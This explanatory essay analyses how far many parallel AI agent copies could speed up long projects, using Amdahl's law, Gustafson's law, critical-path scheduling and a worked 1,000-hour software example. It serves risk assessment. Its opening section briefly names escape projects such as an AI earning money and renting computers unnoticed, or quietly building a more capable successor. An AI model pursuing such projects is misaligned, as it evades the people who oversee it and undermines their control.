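# Sequential Dependencies and the Limits of Running Long Projects on Many AI Copies

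## What it means to replace one long-running AI agent with many copies

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It reads files, runs programs and uses the results to decide what to do next. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run many sessions at once, each of which is called a *copy*, or *instance*. A thousand copies need roughly a thousand times the computing power of one, but nobody has to recruit or train them, and they can all start work at the same time.

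Many copies of an AI agent might substitute for a *long-horizon agent*, a single agent that can complete a project of weeks or months without losing track of the work. No developer yet has a dependable one. If a single agent would lose track in the third week, perhaps a thousand copies could each work for a few hours and finish the project together. How well this works depends on the project, because some steps cannot begin until others have finished, and extra copies have nothing useful to do in the meantime.

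Whether many copies can replace one long-running agent matters to people who assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Many of the ways a system could escape human control are long projects, such as earning money and renting computers unnoticed, or doing the research that leads to a more capable successor. An assessor who finds that a model cannot sustain months of work may conclude that it cannot yet carry out these projects. That conclusion is safe only if many copies working together could not complete them either. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developers treat the automation of AI research as a key capability to monitor because some economic models predict that it could compress many years of progress into months.

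There is also reason to think copies might help. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than having the skill for any single one. If that is the weakness, short assignments avoid it. But some agent still has to divide up the work and combine the results, and in many teams one copy, the *orchestrator*, does this.

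### How long a task one agent finishes, and how large the teams are

METR rates a model by its time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model completes with a given probability, such as 50%. A ten-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent ran. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

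In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, and a model released soon afterwards reached about twelve (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

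The one-week figure is uncertain because most of the human completion times behind it are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The kind of task matters more. METR's longest time horizons come from tasks that a computer can grade. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research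 acceleration*, 2026). Two months later, the company said its agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80 per cent success rate, the real-work horizon was about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, according to Faisal, and the estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. So single agents now manage days of well-specified, checkable work but often fail on a few hours of ordinary work. Neither body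 of evidence shows that one agent can reliably carry a project for months.

Teams of agents have grown large. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a feature of its Antigravity coding tool in which named agents split a task and post to a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how the coding company Cursor had swarms of agents build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. According to its *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI offers up to 300 sub-agents on a single request.

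Anthropic has gone further, with a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that this team wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days. The difference does not show how much the extra copies contributed, because the larger team also ran a different model, started with 47 lemmas from the first proof and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. How much such teams add is disputed, and Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms dramatically increase capability.

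### More work, an earlier finish, or better odds

Extra copies might do more work per day, finish a project sooner, or make each step more likely to be right. These benefits are easy to confuse, but a bakery, for example, can gain one without the others.

Suppose a baker makes one sourdough loaf at a time, and each loaf takes a day, most of it spent waiting for the dough to rise. If nine more bakers join, each with an oven, the bakery can make ten loaves a day. But a customer who orders one loaf this morning still has to wait until tomorrow, because extra bakers don't make the dough rise faster. Now suppose the loaf is for a wedding, and one loaf in five comes out badly. All ten bakers can make one, and the customer can take the best. At least one will almost certainly be good, but it still won't be ready until tomorrow, and the bakery will have used a whole day's output on a single order.

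Giving many AI copies the same task and choosing the best result works only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one and the copies don't all fail together. If they all make the same serious mistake, there is no good result to choose.

With AI agents, more work per day is the easiest of the three to get. One of Moonshot AI's showcase requests is to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Every niche is a separate search, so a hundred sub-agents can search at once. METR does not count jobs like this as long tasks. By its definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

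The extra copies also have to do different work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two factories doing the same thing make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that write the same paper add little more than one team would.

Finishing a project sooner is harder. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat this several times. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so better tools than today's could loosen this limit. Even in work that suits a swarm, speed can increase far less than the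 number of agents. Moonshot AI reports up to 300 sub-agents working at once and a running time at best 4.5 times shorter than a single agent's.

As with the wedding loaf, more attempts improve the odds only if someone can pick out a good one and the attempts don't all fail together. Picking is easy when the attempts are programs that either pass their tests or fail them, but not when they are research plans. Copies of one model are also likely to fail together, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell notes that the biases of today's instances are highly correlated, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

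The three gains raise different concerns for an assessor. If a long plan fails because a lone agent is bound to make a mistake somewhere in several hundred steps, doing more work does not fix the problem, but better odds of success at each step might. If the plan has to succeed before anyone notices it, how quickly it is finished matters most.

### Dependencies and the words for describing them

Whether more copies can finish a project sooner depends on how its steps are connected. A *dependency* exists when one step cannot start, or cannot be chosen well, until another has finished. For example, nobody can test a program that does not exist yet. Other dependencies arise because one step reveals what the next should be. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A second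 copy cannot start on the next fault until the current repair exposes it.

A *dependency graph* is a diagram of a project's steps, with an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result. Anthropic's earlier Fermat team used something close to one, a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements agents had split it into. Any agent could look up which unproved pieces were ready for work. Martin reports that before the team had the graph, its attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

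The graph and the time each step takes are enough to calculate the quantities that matter for running copies in parallel. *Total work* is the number of hours one agent would need to do every step. The *serial share* is the fraction of total work that only one copy at a time can do. The *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that takes the most hours. Its length in hours is the shortest time in which the project can finish, however many copies are available. *Speedup* is the time one copy needs for the project divided by the time many copies need, so a speedup of three means that the copies finish in a third of the time.

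A graph drawn up for a single worker leaves out *coordination cost*, the extra work that exists only because several copies share a project: dividing it, passing on context, merging results and reconciling them when they conflict. Each classical account of the limit concerns a different quantity. Amdahl's law deals with the serial share, critical-path analysis with the longest chain, and Brooks's law with coordination cost.

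### An example project of 1,000 hours

These quantities are easier to compare using a hypothetical software project whose total work would take one copy 1,000 working hours.

| Step | Hours | Can start when |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: what the program must do and how its parts connect | 20 | at once |
| Eight independent modules, 100 hours each | 800 | the specification is complete |
| Integration: joining the modules into one program | 80 | all eight modules are complete |
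| Test round | 50 | integration is complete |
| Fixes and retesting | 50 | the test round is complete |

Only the eight modules can be built in parallel. Work on them can't start until the specification is finished, because modules that exchange data must use the same format. Integration can't start until the last module is finished, and the fixes must come after the tests, which show what needs fixing. In the dependency graph, arrows lead from the specification to each module, from each module to integration, and then through the remaining steps one at a time.

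One copy working day and night would need about six weeks for all this. A person working at the same pace for 40 hours a week would need nearly half a year, which puts the work among the months-long projects that worry risk assessors.

The example is simpler than a real project, and its simplifications err in both directions. It understates what a large team could do by assuming that no module is split into smaller pieces. It overstates the benefit of using copies by assuming that they share context without overhead, that the specification contains no mistakes, and that one round of fixes is enough. In practice, a mistake in the specification could spoil eight modules at once, whereas a lone agent might have caught it while writing the first.

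The largest assumption is that every copy completes its step correctly. If the hours were measured in a human expert's time, each module would take the expert two and a half working weeks, more than twice as long as the tasks that the best single agents now finish.

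## Amdahl's law and the serial share of a project

Amdahl's law gives the largest speedup that extra workers can produce when part of a job must be done by one worker at a time. It comes from computer design. In 1967, Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, disagreed with some engineers who believed that single processors had reached their limits and that further progress meant connecting many of them.

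Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", which managed data rather than solving the problem, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A machine built for a single purpose might halve it, but almost certainly could not cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

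The paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries Amdahl's name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose one copy needs one unit of time for a whole project, and call the serial share s. The serial steps take time s however many copies are available. The remaining steps would take one copy 1 − s, so N copies that divide them evenly need (1 − s)/N. Speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

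speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its ceiling of 1/s. For Amdahl's own range, the ceiling is 5 if housekeeping falls from 40% of the original work to 20%, and about 7.5 if it falls to 13%.

In the example software project, the specification, integration, testing and fixes take 200 of the 1,000 hours, so s is 0.2. Eight copies finish in 300 hours, a speedup of 3.3. Sixteen copies take 250 hours, a speedup of 4, and a hundred take 208 hours, a speedup of 4.8. The speedup can't exceed 5, however many copies are used. The figures for 16 and 100 copies assume that several copies can share a module. If each module needs a single copy from start to finish, a ninth copy has nothing to do, and the critical path sets a tighter limit.

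The serial share matters more as the team grows:

| Serial share | 8 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Reducing the serial share from 5% to 1% increases the speedup by about a quarter with eight copies, but more than fourfold with a thousand. A rough guess at the serial share is therefore good enough for a small team but not for a very large one.

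*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, which the researchers assigned to agents in advance. In the most parallel version, 18 of the tasks were independent. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The speedups followed the predicted order, and the most serial version gained almost nothing from extra agents. Even the most parallel version typically ran only about 2.2 times faster, significantly below the formula's limit of 3.6 for five agents. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash caused most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below the limit. Because the researchers chose the dependencies themselves, the experiment supports the formula but does not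 show how large the serial share is in real projects.

### Gustafson's reply: larger problems in the same time

Amdahl's formula assumes that the project stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people almost never keep the problem the same size when they get a bigger computer. At Sandia National Laboratories, researchers who got more processors ran more detailed simulations and waited about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grew, while serial parts such as loading the program took the same time.

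Gustafson therefore fixed the running time and let the problem grow. Let s′ be the fraction of the time on the parallel machine that goes to serial work. In one unit of time, N processors do s′ of serial work and N × (1 − s′) of parallel work. A single processor would need the sum of the two, so:

scaled speedup = s′ + N × (1 − s′)

When the parallel part of a problem grows with the number of processors, N, the speedup rises linearly with N, without a ceiling. On a machine with 1,024 processors, three simulations with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8% reached speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. For a problem of fixed size with the same serial shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200.

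The example project can grow in the same way. Suppose a hundred copies build a program with a hundred modules, each taking 100 hours. If the other steps still take 200 hours, the copies finish in 300 hours, while one copy would need 10,200. The speedup is 34, and the serial share falls from 20% of the total work to about 2%. But the other steps would probably take longer, because joining a hundred modules is harder than joining eight. Gustafson's result depends on serial work not growing with the problem, and loading a program meets that condition much better than integrating one does.

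Gustafson's formula suits projects that become more valuable as they cover more cases, such as searching a thousand programs for security flaws or testing a long list of chemical compounds. It doesn't help a customer who wants the original eight-module program sooner. Similarly, an intruder with many copies can try a thousand companies in the time it takes to try one, but trying more companies does not shorten the sequence of steps needed to get into a particular bank before its staff notice.

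Programmers may well use AI agents the way Gustafson described, to take on more work. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*, a blog post from January 2026, predicts that programmers will do this rather than do the same work with fewer people, and that they will keep adding agents until the human effort of coordinating them becomes the limit.

### More copies and faster steps

The same arithmetic applies when a tool makes some steps faster and nobody adds any workers. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, then:

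speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

This is Amdahl's formula with k in place of N and 1 − f in place of s, so it is easy to confuse the two fractions. The serial share, s, limits the speedup from extra copies, while 1 − f is the share of work that a faster tool does not speed up, and it limits the speedup from that tool.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as the model writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has already become the bottleneck, and that Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The version of the law that applies here is the one for faster tools. Much of the review can be done in parallel, since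 a hundred reviewers could read a hundred unrelated changes at once. By contrast, a long chain of repairs to one program is serial, but a faster model would still shorten it.

In the example project, eight copies that each work twice as fast would finish in 150 hours, 6.7 times faster than one ordinary copy. No number of ordinary copies could make the project more than 5 times faster, because that requires doing the serial steps faster.

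On one reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain in productivity is worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, which is different from having four times as many staff. A discussion on the Redwood Research blog calls speeding up the staff "serial labor acceleration" and adding more staff "parallel labor acceleration".

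Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate in *Takeoff Forecast* that making every researcher at a leading AI company 30 times faster would speed up AI research about sevenfold. The gain is less than thirtyfold because the company's computers would be no faster, so each researcher would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. Also having 30 times as many researchers would multiply the rate of progress by only about another three, with a range of 1.5 to 6. They extrapolated the first figure from small informal polls and brainstormed the second, but the estimated gain from faster researchers is much larger than the gain from more of them.

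### Does AI research always hide slow steps?

*Takeoff Forecast* supports "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its median estimates imply that people working without AI would need more than a century to get from an AI that codes better than any human to superintelligence. AI systems doing the research would shorten this to about a year by speeding up progress 5 times at first, then 25, 250 and eventually 2,000 times.

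*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that speedups this large require AI to accelerate almost every part of the research. AI research includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others. By Amdahl's formula, a 250-fold speedup is possible only if at most 0.4% of the work continues at its old pace, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if at most 0.05% does. The essay argues that in practice the law often starts to matter at speedups as small as twofold.

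The comment thread *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI doesn't help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the scenario's AI researchers are 30 times faster than people as well as more numerous. Even if they were only slightly better than people at the ten activities and could not divide up the work at all, they would finish it 30 times faster, which would raise the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt also pointed out that the scenario defines its "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do the whole job of the best human researcher. By that definition, it can speed up every important activity. Greenblatt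 therefore thinks any remaining limit has to come from something like a shortage of computing power.

The essay's author accepted that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of these definitions, but a disagreement remained about how long it would take to build such a system. Until one was built, the author expected some work to be beyond AI, and thought that many fast agents might be worth little if they chose experiments badly.

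Greenblatt's answer works because the AI researchers are fast. It doesn't change the original calculation for copies that work at a human pace. If 1% of the work is serial, even a million such copies cannot exceed a hundredfold speedup. But the claim that such a 1% always exists rests on experience rather than proof. The essay's author called the law mathematics combined with "long experience of how complex systems tend to decompose".

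### Replacing scarce work with plentiful work

Another reply to Amdahl's law is that the serial share need not stay fixed. If one kind of work becomes abundant, people can change their methods to use more of it and less of the scarce kind. "AI 2027" gives the example of an AI that is no faster at carrying out experiments but much better at choosing them. Progress could more than double even if carrying out experiments had taken half of researchers' time, because fewer experiments would be wasted.

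Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, one after another. Each takes five days to code and five days to run and interpret, so the whole project takes 200 days. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, each experiment takes just over five days and the project takes 101 days, a speedup of just under 2. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 100 days, so faster coding alone cannot exceed a speedup of 2, the limit given by Amdahl's formula.

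Now suppose the researchers use the faster coding to test each experiment for bugs and to measure more things at once. If they then need only 12 experiments, the project takes about 61 days, a speedup of 3.3. This exceeds the old limit of 2 because the plan has changed. But the 12 experiments still take five days each after the coding, so faster coding alone cannot bring the new plan below 60 days.

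Economists describe how easily one kind of work can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, applies it to coding and the rest of a researcher's job. At an elasticity of zero, where the two cannot replace each other at all, Kwa's formula reduces to Amdahl's. If coding takes half of the time at first and then becomes 100 times faster, the formula gives:

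| Elasticity | Speedup | Ceiling with unlimited coding speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | none |

The dispute therefore turns largely on one number. Below an elasticity of 1, substitution raises the ceiling but does not remove it.

Kwa estimates the elasticity from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If researchers spent half their time coding and nothing could replace the other half, even instant coding would only double the time they had for everything else, so they could use only twice as much code. Anthropic reports eight times as much, so Kwa rejects an elasticity of zero and argues that it is probably at least 0.5.

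The evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code. If AI writes longer code for the same job, a plausible correction lowers the increase to about 4.4-fold, still more than double. A bigger problem is that people may write code they barely need because it has become easy or fun. Such code adds to the count without replacing any other work. Kwa considers this plausible but still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve.

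Substitution can plausibly raise a project's speedup above a limit of 2x or 5x. To reach the speedups of 250x or 2,000x in "AI 2027", it would have to replace nearly all of the slow work, and Kwa's estimate gives little reason to expect faster coding alone to achieve that.

### Human judgment as the serial share

If people still direct the agents, they may be the slow part. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a long series of small decisions. For some fraction of them, which Liang calls novelty, the agent cannot infer what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also has to check the agent's work, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. In the model, each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, so a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. This holds even with a better agent, which reduces the effort per decision.

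The novelty fraction corresponds to the serial share in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of scientific work is insight that has to happen in sequence and the rest is routine, the speedup can be at most tenfold. Liang notes that this fits a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. But Liang assumed the 90/10 split rather than measuring it.

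The paper's simulations do not test the model either, as Liang acknowledges. In them, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, but the program assigns a fixed average amount of effort to each decision, which makes that result almost inevitable. Liang also cites a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, and attributes the slowdown to the high novelty of their tasks. No one measured how novel those tasks were, so the trial cannot confirm this explanation.

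Human judgment is also not obviously serial. Several people can make unrelated decisions at the same time, and Liang's extension of the model to organisations divides the human work among several people. Judgment limits the speedup in Amdahl's sense only if one person has to make every decision or each decision depends on the last.

The fraction of a project that needs a person may also shrink. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models to suggest the next step. A separate model, given how each session had ended, rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures suggest that models can take over some of the decisions that people now make, but they do not show that models have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments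 when the researcher had chosen badly.

Handing those decisions to AI would not make them parallel. Liang argues that each new insight depends on understanding the last, so extra copies cannot speed up this sequence, but a system that thinks 100 times faster could get through a year of it in a few days. Known cyberattacks and other uses of existing knowledge, however, need few new insights, so very little of that work is serial in Liang's model.

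## Critical paths and the longest chain of dependent steps

Amdahl's formula assumes that any number of copies can share the work that is not serial. Few projects can be divided this way, so estimating how much extra copies can help requires mapping the whole dependency graph and finding the longest path through it.

Planners have had a procedure for finding the critical path since the 1950s. The chemical company duPont wanted to know whether computers could help it schedule large engineering projects, and the computer maker Remington Rand lent it a specialist. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes the resulting method.

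### The critical path method

A planner first lists the steps, how long each takes and which other steps must finish before it can start. The calculation then makes two passes through the graph of these dependencies.

The first pass runs forwards and finds each step's earliest start. A step that depends on nothing can start at hour 0, and any other step can start once all the steps it depends on have finished. The latest finishing time of any step is the shortest time the project can take.

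The second pass works backwards from that time to find the latest time each step can start without delaying the project. The difference between a step's latest and earliest start is its slack, which Kelley and Walker called float. A step without slack is critical. At least one unbroken chain of critical steps runs from the start of the project to its end, and that chain is the critical path.

To give the example project some slack, suppose that one of its modules takes only 60 hours:

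| Step | Hours | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of seven modules | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The short module | 60 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Integration | 80 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Test round | 50 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Fixes and retesting | 50 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

The copy that builds the short module can start 40 hours late without delaying the project. In the original project, where all eight modules take 100 hours, no step has any slack. The longest chain is 20 + 100 + 80 + 50 + 50 = 300 hours, so eight copies finish in 300 hours and a ninth wouldn't shorten that. A delay to any one module delays the project, but speeding up one module doesn't help, because the other seven still take 100 hours.

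Most steps in a real project are not critical. DuPont first tested the critical path method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. Its planners divided the work into 393 jobs, of which only about 10% were critical. They calculated that the company could finish two months early at no extra cost, and another two months early for 1% more in direct costs, because it would have to speed up only a few jobs. These savings were only predicted, since DuPont did not use the schedule to run the construction. But it did use the method to plan maintenance shutdowns at its Louisville works, and cut their average length from 125 hours to 93.

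A planner can also shorten the path by splitting the steps on it. Suppose each module in the example divides into ten independent pieces of 10 hours. The longest chain falls to 20 + 10 + 80 + 50 + 50 = 210 hours, and eighty copies can finish in that time. Eight copies still need 300 hours, since each has ten pieces to build. Integration, testing and fixes now take 180 of the 210 hours, so splitting the modules further could save less than 10 hours. The pieces have to be independent because, if each one built on the last, the ten would take 100 hours, the same as the whole module.

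Splitting the modules makes them quicker to finish and easier for today's agents. The best single agents can manage checkable tasks of about a working week, and a 10-hour piece is well within that limit. But integration still takes 80 hours, about twice the limit. After the split, the steps that take most of the time are also the ones an agent is most likely to fail.

A long critical path does not by itself require a long-horizon agent. One copy can write the specification and another can do the integration, provided the second receives everything it needs from the first. The length of the path determines how long the project takes, even if a different copy does each step.

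### How quickly a given number of copies can finish

When there are always enough copies, a project takes as long as its critical path. With fewer copies, it still takes at least that long. It also takes at least the total work divided by the number of copies, because each copy can do only an hour of work in an hour.

Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, found an upper limit as well. It holds for any schedule in which no copy sits idle while a step is ready to start. Graham showed that in such a schedule there is one chain of dependent steps with a useful property: whenever some copy is idle, another copy is working on a step in that chain. The chain cannot be longer than the critical path, C. At most N − 1 copies are idle at once, so the total idle time is at most (N − 1) × C. The N copies' combined time is the total work, W, plus the idle time. Dividing by N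 gives:

finishing time ≤ C + (W − C)/N

Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, derived the same expression differently, by taking a schedule for unlimited processors and having a smaller number of processors work through it one step at a time. The upper limit is always less than the sum of the two lower limits. Blumofe and Leiserson (1999) point out in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* that such a schedule therefore never takes more than twice the best possible time.

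For the example project, with whole modules, the limits in hours are:

| Copies | Total work ÷ copies | Critical path | Upper limit | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 300 | 650 | 600 |
| 4 | 250 | 300 | 475 | 400 |
| 8 | 125 | 300 | 388 | 300 |
| 100 | 10 | 300 | 307 | 300 |

Five, six or seven copies do no better than four, because with fewer than eight copies at least one has to build two modules.

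Amdahl's law is a special case of these limits. If the parallel work divides into very small independent pieces, the critical path consists almost entirely of the serial steps. If the total work is 1 and the critical path is s, the upper limit becomes s + (1 − s)/N, which is the finishing time in Amdahl's formula. For any project, the greatest possible speedup is the total work divided by the critical path, which is 1/s in Amdahl's case and 1,000/300, or 3.3, for the example project with whole modules. The project can't reach Amdahl's ceiling of 5 unless the modules can be divided without limit.

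The critical path can limit a project that has no serial share. Suppose a project consists of two separate chains of dependent steps, each 500 hours long. There is always work for two copies, so the serial share is zero and Amdahl's formula puts no ceiling on the speedup. But a third copy would have nothing to do, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.

Extra processors can make a job slower. In Graham's model, a free processor takes the first ready step on a fixed list. An additional processor may start a minor step early and still be busy with it when an urgent one becomes ready. In contrived cases, going from eight processors to nine can lengthen a job by almost 78%. Reordering the list prevents this, but finding the best order is not simple. Graham reported that even the rule of starting with whichever step has the longest chain ahead of it can take nearly twice the best possible time when there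 are many processors.

These results say nothing about the overheads of sharing work. Brent's model explicitly ignores the time that processors spend communicating and fetching data.

### When some steps take longer than expected

The calculations so far assume that each step takes exactly as long as planned. In practice some modules will turn out to be harder than others, and integration has to wait for the slowest. If each of eight modules has a 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all eight are ready is only 43%.

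How long the wait lasts depends on how much the times vary. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 hours. Many modules then finish quickly, a few take several times the average, and a module that has already taken a long time has as much work left, on average, as one that has just begun. With eight copies working, the first module is ready after an average of 100/8 hours. The second takes another 100/7 hours, and so on, until the last copy is working alone for an average of 100 hours. The total is:

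100 × (1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 272 hours

The project now takes 472 hours on average instead of 300, although the average module takes no longer than before. With a thousand modules and a thousand copies, the last module would be ready after about 749 hours. Exponential times vary widely, and the effect is weaker when module times vary less. If every time between 50 and 150 hours were equally likely, the last of eight modules would take about 139 hours.

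Uncertainty about how long steps will take is another reason to split them up. When every piece took exactly 10 hours, dividing the modules into eighty pieces saved a team of eight no time. Now suppose the times are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 hours, and each copy starts a new piece as soon as it finishes one. The eight copies then finish all the pieces in about 117 hours on average, instead of 272, because a copy that finishes early takes over work that would otherwise wait. The saving is smaller if the pieces of a difficult module all run late together.

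Schedules based on averages miss this effect. In the late 1950s, the US Navy used a similar method, called PERT, to manage the Polaris missile programme and its roughly 3,000 contractors and agencies. Planners asked for optimistic, likely and pessimistic estimates for each job, then calculated dates from the expected durations. Kelley and Walker objected that this makes the dates too early. They recommended using the full range of possible durations for each job and taking the latest finish time wherever several jobs meet.

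### Why one step has to wait for another

An arrow in a dependency graph shows that one step waits for another, but not why. The reason determines whether a copy that thinks faster would shorten the wait.

| Reason for waiting | Example | Does faster thinking help? |
|---|---|---|
| The step needs another step's output | Integration needs the finished modules | Yes, if a copy produces the output by thinking |
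| A result determines what to do next | A test shows which fault to repair | Partly: interpreting the test gets faster, running it does not |
| A physical or institutional process has to finish | Concrete has to set, or a company has to release funds | No |
| Several steps need one scarce resource | Two experiments need the same computer cluster | Only if thinking keeps the resource occupied |

When a step depends on a result that isn't ready, copies can sometimes start the step early by guessing the result, though their work may be wasted if the guess is wrong. Guessing doesn't shorten the time a physical process takes, such as concrete setting.

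Kelley and Walker put deliveries and the authorisation of funds into their diagrams as jobs, although nobody on the project was working on them. Such waits lengthen the critical path without adding to the total work, so an estimate based only on working hours leaves them out. It can also be hard to tell which waits are critical without calculating. The chemical plant project had 156 design and delivery constraints, and the calculation showed that only seven deliveries were critical. DuPont's regular schedulers had left three of them off their own list.

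People can sometimes reduce the delay from a physical wait by starting it earlier or changing the method. A copy can order a part on the first day, before anyone needs it. Kelley gave the example of a builder who can choose ordinary or quick-setting concrete, but nothing in between. Extra labour doesn't change how long either takes to set.

A scarce resource creates a different kind of dependency, because the steps that need it can usually go in any order as long as they don't overlap. Three jobs that need the same crew can go in six possible orders. Kelley and Walker advised planners not to draw any of these orders into the diagram, since fixing one hides the others. They first calculated a schedule as though there were enough workers, then moved jobs within their slack. In one case, the schedule required 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and fitting the work to eight lengthened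 the critical path by about 20%. Garey and Graham later added limited resources to Graham's mathematical model in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints* (1975).

Time spent waiting on physical processes limits the speedup from faster thinking, as in Amdahl's formula for faster tools. If running tests on machines takes 40 of the 300 hours on the example's critical path, copies that do everything else ten times faster shorten the path to 26 + 40 = 66 hours, a speedup of about 4.5 times rather than ten.

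### Problems that may be inherently sequential

Different plans for the same goal can have critical paths of different lengths. Adding a thousand numbers one at a time takes 999 additions in a row, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds if the additions in each round happen at the same time. The main theorem in Brent extends this to formulas that mix addition, multiplication and division, however deeply their brackets are nested. With enough processors, the time needed to evaluate such a formula grows only with the logarithm of its length.

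Computer scientists doubt that every calculation has such a shortcut. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes a group of problems called P-complete. These are the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one has found a highly parallel algorithm for any of them.

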